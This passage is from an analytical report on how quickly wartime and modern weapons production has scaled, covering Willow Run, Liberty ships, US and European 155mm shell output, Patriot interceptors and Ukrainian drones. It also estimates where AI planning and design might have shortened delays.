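The method can still save time with expensive weapons, but it puts lives at risk. The US Army ordered the B-29 bomber in large numbers before the first one flew in September 1942. Its engines were prone to fire, and in February 1943 a prototype crashed, killing everyone on board and many people on the ground. Finished bombers then went to modification centres, where mechanics struggled in early 1944 to make all the outstanding changes. Even so, the B-29 flew its first combat mission in June 1944, less than two years after its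 first flight. A peacetime programme would be unlikely to match that pace.

Hidden faults can take years to find and fix, as they did with the Mark 14 torpedo. The US Navy went to war with it in 1941 after hardly testing it with live warheads, partly because each torpedo was so expensive. The torpedo ran too deep, its magnetic detonator was unreliable, and its contact detonator often failed on a direct hit. Each fault hid the next, so the Navy had to find them one at a time, and it didn't correct the last major one until late 1943. Meanwhile, submarine crews risked their lives firing torpedoes that didn't explode. An AI might have suspected all three faults at once, but the Navy would still have had to fire torpedoes to confirm them.

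Peacetime programmes take the same risk on a smaller scale. The US Air Force plans to start producing a new radar for its B-52 bombers with what GAO called "very little development flight testing completed", Military Times reported. If the remaining faults are in the software, one correction can go to every aircraft, but hardware faults have to be repaired on each one. Suppose a factory makes 100 missiles a month, troops discover a fault after five months, and engineers need three more to design a new part. By then 800 missiles need repair. An AI that designed the part overnight would reduce that to 500, but mechanics would still have to open up each missile.

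## How quickly have factories and war industries been built?

A weapon that has passed its tests still needs a factory. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, uses factory construction times to estimate how soon industry could make robots in large numbers. Building a factory on an empty site (a *greenfield* factory) usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière think a Chinese builder with unlimited money could finish in 6 to 9 months. Converting an existing factory (a *retrofit*) takes 6 to 10 months in the United States.

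The main examples are car plants, because assembling a car resembles assembling a robot. Tesla's Shanghai factory made its first trial cars eight months after ground-breaking. Ford converted its Louisville plant, which covers 3 million square feet, from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Weapons plants may take longer, since car plants don't have to handle explosives. The Shanghai figure also leaves out the time needed to ramp up production after the first trial cars.

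If an American company and a Chinese company both start building on empty sites, the Chinese company will finish roughly 12 to 18 months earlier, which is enough to cancel a one-year capability lead. The American company could make up most of that time by converting an existing plant, if it can find a suitable one.

### Willow Run

The best-documented attempts to build war industries quickly date from the Second World War. In May 1940 President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 military aircraft. US factories made about twice that number in 1944 alone, although two leading economists had estimated that the country didn't have the capacity to make 50,000, according to Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023).

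Ford built its Willow Run plant, near Detroit, to make the B-24, a heavy bomber that Consolidated Aircraft had already designed. The dates come from *Chronology*, a timeline of the plant and its workers' housing.

| Date | Months since ground-breaking | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1941 | −2 | Army Air Corps sends Ford letters of intent |
| 18 April 1941 | 0 | Ford breaks ground |
| June 1942 | 14 | Workforce reaches 22,435 |
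| 10 September 1942 | 17 | First B-24 |
| June 1943 | 26 | Workforce peaks at 42,506 |
| August 1943 | 28 | Army Air Forces confront Ford over missed schedules |
| March 1944 | 35 | One B-24 every 63 minutes |
| June 1944 | 38 | Workforce down to 28,411 |

The Willow Run plant took 17 months to produce its first bomber and another 18 to reach a rate of about one an hour. Workers reached that rate in April 1944, when they finished 453 aircraft in 468 hours of shifts, according to The Henry Ford's museum page *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

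Much of the early delay came from tooling. Nine hundred people worked day and night to design it, and the plant eventually needed more than 30,000 metal dies, as many as eight or nine car model changes would require, according to the Ann Arbor District Library. Ford's methods also depended on a fixed design, but the government kept changing the B-24, and each change meant slow and expensive work on the assembly line. Housing was so scarce that some workers camped near the plant until the police evicted them in August 1942. The first public housing for workers opened six months later.

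The workforce at Ford's Willow Run plant shrank by a third between June 1943 and June 1944 while output rose. This was partly because Ford had handed some work to subcontractors, but the plant had also become much better at making bombers. As Ford was preparing to build 650 B-24s a month, the government cut its orders because it wanted the newer B-29, which other companies made. By June 1945 Willow Run had produced 8,685 B-24s, including 1,893 as kits for other plants to finish.

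### Liberty ships and synthetic rubber

Sixteen American yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, plain cargo ships built to a standard design, in four years. Thompson (1999), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, reports that each yard's first ships took more than six months from keel laying to delivery, and that by late 1943 the yards needed thirty days. Labour productivity rose by about 40 per cent a year.

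The thirty days exclude work done before the keel was laid. Yards had learned to weld large sections of a ship elsewhere on the site and lift them into place. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* gives an average of 85 days per ship in 1943, with 35 days of prefabrication, 40 on the slipway and 10 of fitting out. The *Robert E. Peary*, which went from keel to launch in under five days in November 1942, depended on the same preparation and is a poor guide to normal output.

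Even 85 days sounds slow for an industry that delivered 3.4 ships a day. The yards managed it by working on many ships at once:

ships under construction = deliveries per day × days per ship = 3.4 × 85 = 289

Halving the time to build each ship would have freed slipways and workers for more ships, but the yards could also raise output by adding slipways. A country can likewise raise missile output by adding production lines, as long as it has the workers and materials to run them.

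Synthetic rubber was harder because the United States had almost no industry to expand. By April 1942 Japan had cut off nearly all of its natural rubber. Output of the main synthetic type was 3,271 long tons by mid-1942 and reached 756,000 by 1945, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). That almost equals the 781,000 long tons of natural rubber the country used in 1941. Denain and Rivière say the build-up took four years, even with huge government funding and wartime urgency.

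Individual plants went up much faster than that. At Institute, West Virginia, construction of the first unit for making butadiene, one of the two main ingredients of synthetic rubber, started in April 1942, and the unit was producing by January 1943. But production also required styrene, plants to combine the two chemicals, and tyre makers who could work with the result. The government had also lost time at the start. Industry representatives presented plans for commercial plants in August 1940, but Jesse Jones, who controlled much of the federal government's lending, resisted paying for more than small experimental ones (Field 2025, *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*).

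The rubber shortage continued despite all that output. Manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber in almost every product, and the natural stockpile fell from 634,000 long tons in April 1942 to 94,000 at the end of 1944. Field thinks the country would have run out if the war had continued into 1946.

### Learning on the job

Engineers noticed before the war that the labour needed to build an aircraft falls as a factory builds more of them. The usual rule is that each doubling of total output cuts the hours per unit by a fixed percentage. If the cut is 20 per cent and the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the thousandth about 10,800. Economists call this *learning by doing*, and it is one reason that increasing production takes time even after the factory is built.

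Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that the classic estimates of this effect are unreliable because the government sent more orders to plants that it expected to deliver. Productive plants therefore gained experience partly because they were already productive. To avoid this problem, he looked at how demand shifted between broad types of aircraft, such as bombers and trainers. Military strategy drove those shifts, so they gave some plants more work for reasons unrelated to how good the plants were.

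Ilzetzki found that an extra 1 per cent of demand raised a production line's output per hour by about a third of a per cent within a year. Over that year, productivity growth was 60 to 100 per cent greater in plants that were already closest to capacity. Those plants were more likely to replace custom building with production lines, sent more work to outside suppliers and limited absenteeism. He calls this "learning by necessity", because managers changed their methods when they had no other way to fill the orders.

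The aircraft industry needed far more people and buildings, as well as better methods, to raise output. Between early 1942 and the wartime peak, hours worked and floor space both grew about 2.5 times, while the number of aircraft grew 3.5 times. Each unit of labour and space therefore produced about 1.4 times as many aircraft (3.5 ÷ 2.5). The gain was much larger by weight, at roughly 250 per cent, because the industry was shifting to bigger aircraft.

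The better methods didn't depend on experienced workers. Boeing's Seattle plant lost many of its craftsmen to the armed forces and to promotion, and replaced them with people who had never worked in a factory. Its output per worker still rose by 240 per cent during the war, largely because managers reorganised the flow of parts. Douglas Aircraft introduced three-dimensional drawings that people could follow without much training. AI could plausibly give new workers instructions of this kind, and spot badly organised workflows, much sooner than wartime managers did. This is probably where it could do most to speed up the expansion of production.

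But factories can lose what they have learned when the product changes. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, calculates that US manufacturing productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945. He blames the sudden switch from familiar to unfamiliar products, along with shortages and hoarding. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) reports that the gains of 1942–43 didn't make up for the drop the year before, and that productivity fell again in 1944 after another round of major product changes.

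Field and Ilzetzki can both be right. A production line gets better at making a bomber the longer it keeps making it, but an economy loses much of what it has learned if it keeps switching products. If AI offered a better missile every six months, a factory that adopted each one would spend much of its time early in the learning curve, when missiles are still expensive to make.

### Before and after a demand shock

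Denain and Rivière also measured how much faster output grew after a *demand shock*, a sudden, large and lasting rise in orders. A multiplier of 2.8 means that a year's output is 2.8 times the previous year's. In the last two columns, which are calculated from their figures, acceleration is the second multiplier divided by the first, and the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(multiplier after the shock). FPV drones are small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.

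| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Acceleration | Doubling time after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 |
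| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a shock speeds up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times. Including rubber and FPV drones would widen the range to between 1.2 and 4.7 times.

Even the narrower range allows very different results. Suppose a company makes 1,000 missiles a year and its output has been growing by 10 per cent annually. Three years after a shock, it would be making about 3,700 a year at the low end, where output is multiplied by 1.54 each year (1.1 × 1.4), and about 14,200 at the high end, where it is multiplied by 2.42 (1.1 × 2.2).

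The acceleration also depends heavily on where an industry starts. American tank output was already growing 2.57-fold a year before the shock, presumably because the country had begun to rearm, so its acceleration looks modest even though output doubled every six months afterwards. Rubber's acceleration looks enormous because output had been flat and close to zero. An annual average also obscures the initial wait, such as the 17 months before Willow Run's first bomber.

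Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether these cases are optimistic or pessimistic as guides to robot production. Demand for a robot that could do most manual work might be much stronger than demand for any of these products, but a government at war can redirect entire industries. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary people run the build-up, so the table doesn't measure what AI managers would add.

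### Could it happen as fast today?

The Depression had left workers and factories idle, which is a common explanation for the wartime speed but applies mainly to the first orders in 1940. Ilzetzki notes that the economy was close to full employment by the time the United States entered the war in December 1941, and most of the surge in munitions came afterwards. Factories had to find new workers, and women made up about 35 per cent of Willow Run's staff at its peak. The War Production Board, which coordinated war industry, freed builders by banning nonessential construction in April 1942. A country that mobilised today without mass unemployment would be in much the same position as the United States in 1942, but without the easier start of 1940.

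Idle machines probably mattered more than idle workers. In normal times, the typical aircraft plant of that period used about 35 per cent of its round-the-clock capacity. By the end of 1942 the figure was 52 per cent, or roughly half as much work again from the same plant. Ilzetzki calls that level unremarkable by modern standards, so today's factories probably have less to gain from extra shifts. Adding floor space took longer. New space came into use about nine months after aircraft companies invested in it, which is close to what a fast Chinese builder manages now.

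Simpler products only partly explain how quickly American factories produced weapons in the Second World War. The Liberty ship was simple, but the B-24 had more than a million parts. The army helped by agreeing to buy standard models and adapt them later at modification centres, which also handled the B-29. A modern government could do the same. However, modern weapons rely more on specialised electronics, which a converted car plant can't make. American factories were also almost entirely safe from attack, which a country fighting an enemy with long-range missiles couldn't count on.

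### A software company's factory

Newer defence companies say they can build weapons much faster than older companies. Anduril, which makes one of the two Collaborative Combat Aircraft, has built a factory, Arsenal-1, near Columbus, Ohio. Its leaders believe the plant will need a fraction of the time and money that other companies require, according to Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026).

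Anduril announced the factory in January 2025 and planned to start production in July 2026. Production started in March 2026, and the first Ohio-built drone, a jet called the Fury, came off the line on 27 July, 557 days after the announcement, according to Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio*. Starting more than three months early is impressive for a Western greenfield plant. But Ford's Willow Run plant took only nine days longer to produce its first bomber, counting from the letters of intent, and it was building a much larger aircraft and already employed more than 20,000 people.

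Arsenal-1 also provides little evidence so far of what software can do for a factory. "We are definitely automation-free to start here," Anduril's John Malone said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). About 30 workers, trained at the company's plants in California, were building the first batches. Production of the Fury was easy to start because Anduril had already built some in California, and because 94 per cent of its components are commercially available, including an engine designed for business jets. An AI that chose parts suppliers already make might therefore save more time than one that ran the assembly line.

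Expanding Arsenal-1 will be a harder test. Anduril plans to make its Roadrunner and Barracuda weapons and a classified product there by the end of 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026). Reuters' *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (2026) reports that the company expects about 250 staff by then and more than 4,000 within a decade.

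The Fury line can make up to 150 aircraft a year as it stands. If it ramped up as slowly as Willow Run, it would reach that rate in early 2028. One year at that rate would produce about as many drones as the Air Force plans to buy from both its suppliers by the end of the decade, so production won't need to ramp up quickly unless orders grow.

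## What has limited Western production of shells and missiles since 2022?

Orders for artillery shells grew very suddenly after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine's allies sent it 155 mm shells, the standard ammunition for NATO howitzers, much faster than their factories could replace them. The main American shell, the M795, was already in service, so no new design was needed. The years since show how much of the fielding lag remains when design takes no time and rich governments are willing to pay.

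### Four years of American targets

The US Army was making about 14,500 shells a month at the time of the invasion, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). In 2023 it made more than 28,000 a month, and officials expected 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of 2024, according to Shephard's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month* reports that the Pentagon raised its 2025 goal from 80,000 a month to 100,000.

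US output of 155mm shells reached 40,000 a month in about August 2024 and then stopped rising. It was still 40,000 a year later, and the Army had put off its goal of 100,000 a month to spring 2026, according to *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025). "It's hard. Supply chains, raw materials, et cetera," an Army spokesman said in Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*.

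In July 2026 the Pentagon's internal watchdog published its *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). It found that output in March was 36,000 155mm rounds a month, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). An Army representative confirmed that output was unchanged in July, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję*.

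| Date | Shells per month | Goal at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 14,500 | none at this scale |
| 2023 | over 28,000 | 80,000 in 2025, later 100,000 |
| About August 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000 by late 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by spring 2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | 100,000, already overdue |
| July 2026 | 36,000 | last of the missing capacity by December 2028 |

The drop from 40,000 to 36,000 may only reflect a different way of counting. Over the whole period output grew by a factor of 2.5, doubling about every three years. Until August 2024 it doubled about every 20 months, close to the 16 months implied by Denain and Rivière's multiplier for American and European shells. The Army spent $4.5 billion on shell production between the invasion and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026), so lack of money doesn't explain the stall.

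### From steel bar to finished round

A howitzer crew needs a steel shell filled with explosive, a fuze to set it off, a propelling charge to fire the shell and a primer to light the charge. Different factories usually make these parts.

Workers first make the shell's body by heating a piece of steel and pressing it into a hollow cup. They then lengthen it, shape the nose and harden the metal. Machinists cut the body to its exact size and fit a soft metal band that will grip the grooves inside the barrel. Inspectors reject any body that misses the specification, because uneven walls make a shell fly badly and a cracked body can burst in the gun.

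Another plant fills the body, usually by pouring in melted explosive. The filling has to cool slowly because cracks and bubbles can make it explode too early. Some shells use mixtures containing RDX, a more powerful explosive, but an M795 holds nearly 11 kg of TNT, so making 100,000 a month would take about 13,000 tonnes a year. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and came to rely mainly on a Polish supplier. The Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky only in November 2024 and expects it to open in about 2028. Until then, filling companies have to find their own TNT. In a May 2026 notice, copied by G2Xchange, the Army offered to provide the metal parts for one filling contract but left the contractor to buy the TNT.

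Propellant depends on nitrocellulose, which chemical plants make by treating cotton or wood fibre with strong acids. European producers have bought much of their cotton fibre from China. Workers turn the nitrocellulose into a dough, press it into grains, dry it and pack measured amounts into charges. In May 2024 an Army official told the defence publisher Janes that the time needed to start up production of energetics, the industry's term for explosives and propellants, was still a challenge (Roaten, *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*).

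The fuze, a small precision device, can hold up the rest of the round. By 28 July 2026 the US Army had received 180 of the 11,947 M1147 rounds it had ordered, a new tank shell with a programmable fuze. Deliveries were supposed to start in 2021 but began in 2024, according to UA.News' *US Army received only 1.5% of planned new tank rounds*. *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) also puts deliveries at 1.5 per cent of those scheduled. Most of a watchdog's explanation is secret, but one section concerns the fuze's failure to meet its reliability requirement. The Army has only one supplier for the round, and has since raised the order to 21,947 and given the same company a second contract.

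### Why doubling one step may add nothing

Every finished round needs one of each part, so over time a country can't produce more rounds than its scarcest input allows:

output = the smallest of (bodies, explosive fills, charges, fuzes, loading capacity)

In this invented example, the figures are thousands per month.

| Case | Bodies | Explosive | Charges | Fuzes | Loading | Finished rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
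| Start | 50 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 45 | 40 |
| Double loading | 50 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Double explosive | 50 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 45 | 45 |
| Double both | 50 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 50 |

Doubling the loading lines adds nothing, because the existing lines already have too little explosive. Doubling the explosive helps only until loading becomes the limit. Doubling both raises output by only a quarter, because the steel shell bodies then run short. A stock of spare parts can hide a shortage for a while, but output falls back when the stock runs out.

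The same arithmetic makes expansion plans slip. If a country expands all five steps at once, and each project independently has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The whole plan will probably be late even though most of the projects are likely to finish on time.

In the American case, steel bodies have been the main problem. Breaking Defense gives the figures plant by plant.

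| Plant | Planned bodies per month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The inspectors called metal parts "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 rounds a month, according to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026). Metal parts may not have been the only limit in March, because the plants were making 10,000 more shell bodies a month than the Army was turning into finished rounds. Some of the extra bodies were presumably on their way to be filled, but the Army had also missed its goal for filling capacity.

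Filling shells should soon stop limiting production. In April 2026 the Army opened a plant in Kansas that will fill 12,000 shells a month (Chambers 2026, *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble*), and one in Arkansas will eventually fill 50,000 (U.S. Army, *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*). With these and a modernised plant in Iowa, the Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 a month by December 2027. If the Texas plant is still making no shell bodies by then, the other three body plants will supply at most 71,000 a month, and nearly half the filling capacity will be idle. Some spare filling capacity may be worth having because it is relatively cheap. The Kansas plant cost the Army $36 million, or $3,000 for each shell of monthly capacity, while the Texas plant cost $469 million, or nearly $16,000.

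Firing shells also wears out gun barrels. Ukraine's use of one type of howitzer created a need for more than 30 new barrels a month, according to a 2024 Pentagon budget document, and the only American plant that makes them couldn't keep up. In autumn 2026 the Army was still looking for companies that could make up to 10 a month within three years, according to Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026).

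### The Texas plant and the German one

General Dynamics won the contract for the Mesquite plant in November 2022 and opened the building, which the Army advertised as highly automated, 18 months later in May 2024. To save time, the company had bought machinery designed for the M107, an older and slightly shorter shell, and tried to adapt it to the M795. Army officials knew the process was unproven but expected it to be faster than waiting for new M795 machinery, according to Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. By March 2026, 40 months after the contract, the plant hadn't made one acceptable shell body. General Dynamics is now replacing the machinery and reportedly spending $200 million of its own money.

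Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, broke ground on a shell plant at Unterlüß in northern Germany on 12 February 2024. Test production began about 15 months later, and the plant opened on 27 August 2025, according to Fiorenza, in *Rheinmetall opens 155 mm artillery shell plant in Unterlüß*. The company planned to make 25,000 shells there in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and up to 350,000 a year from 2027. The 2027 maximum is about 29,000 a month, almost the same as the goal for shell bodies at Mesquite, but the German plant also fills, assembles and packs the shells. The plant cost almost €500 million, according to Rheinmetall (2025).

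Rheinmetall's Unterlüß plant delivered its first batch for Ukraine in July 2026, 29 months after ground-breaking. By September it had still delivered only a "five-digit number" to Ukraine, according to UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands*. The plant has other customers, so this figure doesn't show whether it will meet its target for the year. If it reaches full output in 2027, the project will have taken three to four years, even though Rheinmetall had been manufacturing at Unterlüß for 125 years and already owned a large firing range there. The existing site probably made it easier to find room for explosives at a safe distance from neighbours.

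The Mesquite factory went from contract to opening almost as quickly as the Unterlüß factory went from ground-breaking to opening. But unlike Unterlüß, Mesquite did not have a working production process after it opened.

### Europe's money and its missing forge

In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million artillery rounds within a year, but it delivered only about half of them by the deadline. In July 2023 it adopted the Act in Support of Ammunition Production (ASAP), which provided €500 million to help companies expand. The European Commission spent about three quarters of the money on explosives and propellant, because it judged that these were holding back shell production. It hoped Europe could make two million shells a year by the end of 2025. Estonia's government had estimated European output in early 2023 at 20,000 to 25,000 shells a month, or at most 300,000 a year.

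The law aimed at the right step, but its whole budget was about what Rheinmetall spent at Unterlüß. Companies and national governments had to provide most of the money for a larger expansion, and a capacity target doesn't require anyone to order that many shells. Rheinmetall said in a 2024 statement that it aimed to make up to 700,000 shells and 10,000 tonnes of propellant powder a year across all its plants by 2025. Its later target is 1.5 million shells (Paizs, 2025, *Rheinmetall inaugurates Europe's largest ammunition production facility*).

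France has moved more slowly. It made 30,000 shells in 2022 and now makes 60,000 a year, and in November 2026 the government ordered an expansion to 150,000 by 2029, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). The new equipment will pour explosive, machine the bodies and fit their bands. But only one French company, Forges de Tarbes, can make the hollow bodies, and it went into receivership on 26 October, in the middle of the arms build-up. The government is talking to four companies that might take it over. Without the forge's hollow bodies, the new filling equipment would be mostly idle.

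### Missiles take longer

A guided missile also can't be finished until every part is available, and it has many more parts than a shell. Several come from factories that make nothing similar for civilian customers. The PAC-3 MSE, the interceptor that Patriot air-defence batteries fire at ballistic missiles, destroys its target by hitting it. Lockheed Martin assembles the missile, and Boeing makes its *seeker*, the radar in the nose that guides it during the last seconds.

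A missile's *solid rocket motor* is a case filled with propellant, a mixture of fuel and oxidiser in a rubbery binder. Workers pour the propellant into the case around a shaped core, then leave it to harden for days in a heated building. They X-ray the finished motor, because a crack exposes more propellant to the flame and can make the motor burst. Adding ovens and casting pits lets a factory make more motors at once, but it doesn't shorten the hardening. Safety rules limit how much propellant a building may hold and how close it may stand to others. The United States had six large makers of these motors in the mid-1990s and two by 2022, although new companies have since entered the business.

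| Year | PAC-3 MSE interceptors |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 380 delivered |
| 2025 | 620 delivered, against 550 required by contract |
| 2027 | 650 required by the earlier contract; investment made for 750 |
| 2030 | planned capacity of 2,000 |

The first three rows come from Defense Archives' *Pentagon seeks over 300% increase in PAC-3 MSE production from Lockheed Martin*. The goal of 2,000 comes from a seven-year agreement that Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in January. In July the Pentagon followed with a contract worth up to $58.6 billion, according to *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

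Raising deliveries from 620 in 2025 to 2,000 in 2030 would take growth of about 26 per cent a year, slightly less than the 28 per cent or so a year that Lockheed Martin achieved between 2023 and 2025. The new money would let the company keep up its recent pace for five more years. That could still be hard, because the early gains may have come from the easiest changes.

Final assembly can't expand unless suppliers expand too. In 2025 Boeing agreed to supply up to 750 seekers a year, enough for the old target but far short of the new one. Boeing has since signed its own framework agreement with the Pentagon, as has L3Harris, one of the two established makers of rocket motors. L3Harris has promised more than $1 billion to expand a site in Virginia. Similar increases are planned for other missiles. Lockheed Martin intends to raise capacity for THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at higher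 altitudes, from 96 a year to 400.

Patriot and THAAD interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles each take 25 to 51 months to make after they are ordered. A better interceptor designed by an AI would need many of the same motor plants and electronics suppliers, so producing it might mean making fewer of the existing missiles or waiting for those plants and suppliers to finish expanding.

### What the wars did to the stocks

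The United States had stocks to draw on when it began expanding production. Since 2022 it has given Ukraine more than three million 155 mm shells, sold nearly 218,000 abroad and used over 111,000 in training and tests, according to Altman. Replacing these shells, more than 3.6 million in total, would take over eight years at 36,000 a month, even with no further firing or sales.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, depleted US missile stocks. In its first seven weeks the United States used almost half its Patriot interceptors and at least 45 per cent of its new Precision Strike Missiles, according to a CSIS analysis reported by Fortune (2026). By late July, CSIS estimated that the country had used 65 per cent of its Patriot interceptors and had fewer than 1,000 left, according to Army Times (2026). If so, it had used at most about 1,860, which would take three years to replace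 at the 2025 production rate of 620 a year. Foreign customers also want some of that output. In May, CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* also put the wait for replacement Patriot, THAAD and Tomahawk missiles at three years or more.

These are outside estimates based on public data, and they change. CSIS estimated in April that half the THAAD stock had been used, and in July that 38 per cent had. Even so, seven weeks of fighting used up missiles that will take years to replace. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* concludes that enough remain for any plausible course of the Iran war, and that the danger is in a later war, especially one with China.

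### Physical limits and economic ones

Some of the delay comes from materials and machines. Explosive has to cool, propellant has to harden, and a plant that handles either needs a suitable site, permits and staff who know how to work safely. Forging presses take a long time to arrive, which is why the Army took a risk on presses that turned out to be wrong. The buildings at Scranton are more than a century old, and the company has struggled to upgrade equipment there. In 2023 the Army's head of acquisition, quoted by Defense Daily, said that building new factories and putting advanced machine tools in them was "really the only way to do it".

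Companies also need to expect steady orders before they build factories. Missiles compete badly for money with tanks and ships, which everyone can see, because a missile can sit in a bunker for 20 years and then be scrapped, Mark Cancian of CSIS told the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*. US Air Force spending on missiles rose from $2.6 billion in 2020 to $6 billion in 2024, then fell to $3.7 billion in 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Plans Major Boost in Spending and Research on Mass-Producing Munitions*. A supplier that built a factory for the orders of 2024 would have seen them fall by 38 per cent within two years. The Pentagon now wants $11.4 billion for 2027, but a sensible supplier will allow for another fall.

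The new seven-year agreements are meant to end this uncertainty, and they have already had some effect. Listed companies that signed them reported 31 per cent more capital investment in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But Congress still has to provide the money. The Pentagon requested 3,203 PAC-3 MSE interceptors in its 2027 budget, and funding for 92 per cent of them depends on a separate bill that may not pass.

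Years of low orders have also left few suppliers. General Dynamics runs three of the four plants that were to make bodies for the American shells, and those three account for 85 per cent of the planned output, so a problem at one company can make the country miss its target.

These two kinds of limit reinforce each other. JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that placing more orders won't speed up output while plants, suppliers and workers are in short supply, and that how the government commits its funding also matters. Early, steady orders pay for the plants and workers.

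### What would better AI planning have changed?

A good AI planner would have spotted the TNT problem in 2022, but the Army didn't need better analysis to order a plant sooner. Simple multiplication shows that 100,000 shells a month need 13,000 tonnes of TNT a year, and the industry knew that the United States made none. The Army ordered a plant 33 months after the invasion. If it had ordered one immediately and everything else had gone the same way, American TNT might have been available in 2025 or early 2026 instead of 2028. That would have required someone willing to commit hundreds of millions of dollars before knowing how long the war would last.

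Mesquite is a similar case. An AI could have simulated the forging process and warned that the old machines might not hold the new dimensions, but Army officials already knew the plan was risky. The company missed its first milestones within seven months, and the Army sent a formal letter about the schedule in June 2023. The Army now proposes to make 20,000 bodies a month at Mesquite and get another 9,000 from other plants by December 2028, about 29 months after the watchdog published that plan. If it had ordered the backup capacity in June 2023 and the work had also taken 29 months, the extra bodies would have arrived in about November 2025, one month after the original deadline. The comparison is rough because some work on those other plants had already started by July 2026, but it suggests that acting on the first warning could have saved up to three years on that part of the shortfall.

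AI would probably have helped more directly on the factory floor. It could have compared thousands of rejected parts, suggested new machine settings and guided inexperienced workers through repairs at Scranton. This could plausibly have saved months, though workers would still have had to test each new setting by pressing a shell body and inspecting it.

It could also have checked whether 100,000 was the right number. According to GAO's *DOD Munitions*, published in November 2026, the Pentagon has no overall plan linking munitions production to what its forces need, and it didn't base its expansion of 155 mm output on its total requirement. GAO warned that the services could therefore invest in more of some munitions than they need. An AI could draw up a plan quickly, but the department doesn't regularly check its central munitions data against the services' own records, so the plan might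 rely on wrong stock figures and send money to the wrong factory.

Better planning, if officials had followed it, could thus have prevented much of the overrun since October 2025. It would have done less to shorten the time a new plant needs to reach its full rate, which the schedule at Unterlüß suggests may be three to four years even when the project goes well. Suppliers also would still have had no guarantee that Congress would be buying shells in 2030.

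AI might save more time by changing what the factories have to make. The designers of the Patriot and Tomahawk missiles put performance first and didn't plan for mass production. Newer missiles are cheaper and easier to build. Anduril signed an agreement in May 2026 to supply a ground-launched version of its Barracuda cruise missile, and the Pentagon expects the first 1,000 in 2027, at most 19 months later. The first Tomahawks from a new contract take 34 months. For a planned low-cost interceptor, the Army is buying the rights to separate sections of the design to avoid depending on one manufacturer. An AI designer could go further and reject any part whose supplier has no spare capacity. These are still plans, and cruise missiles can't stop ballistic ones. Lockheed Martin says it can build a simpler Patriot interceptor at less than half the price "in record time", but it hasn't yet shown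 that the missile works.

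## How did Ukraine scale up drone production, and does it carry over to other weapons?

Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and now makes several million a year. Most are small, camera-guided FPVs, and most of those fly only once. Ukraine built this industry while its allies struggled to make enough shells, which, unlike drones, have to be forged.

### Counting the drones

Nearly all the figures come from Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who have orders to win and allies to persuade.

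| Year | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 2023 | 300,000 | 800,000 |
| 2024 | 1.7 million | 2.2 million |
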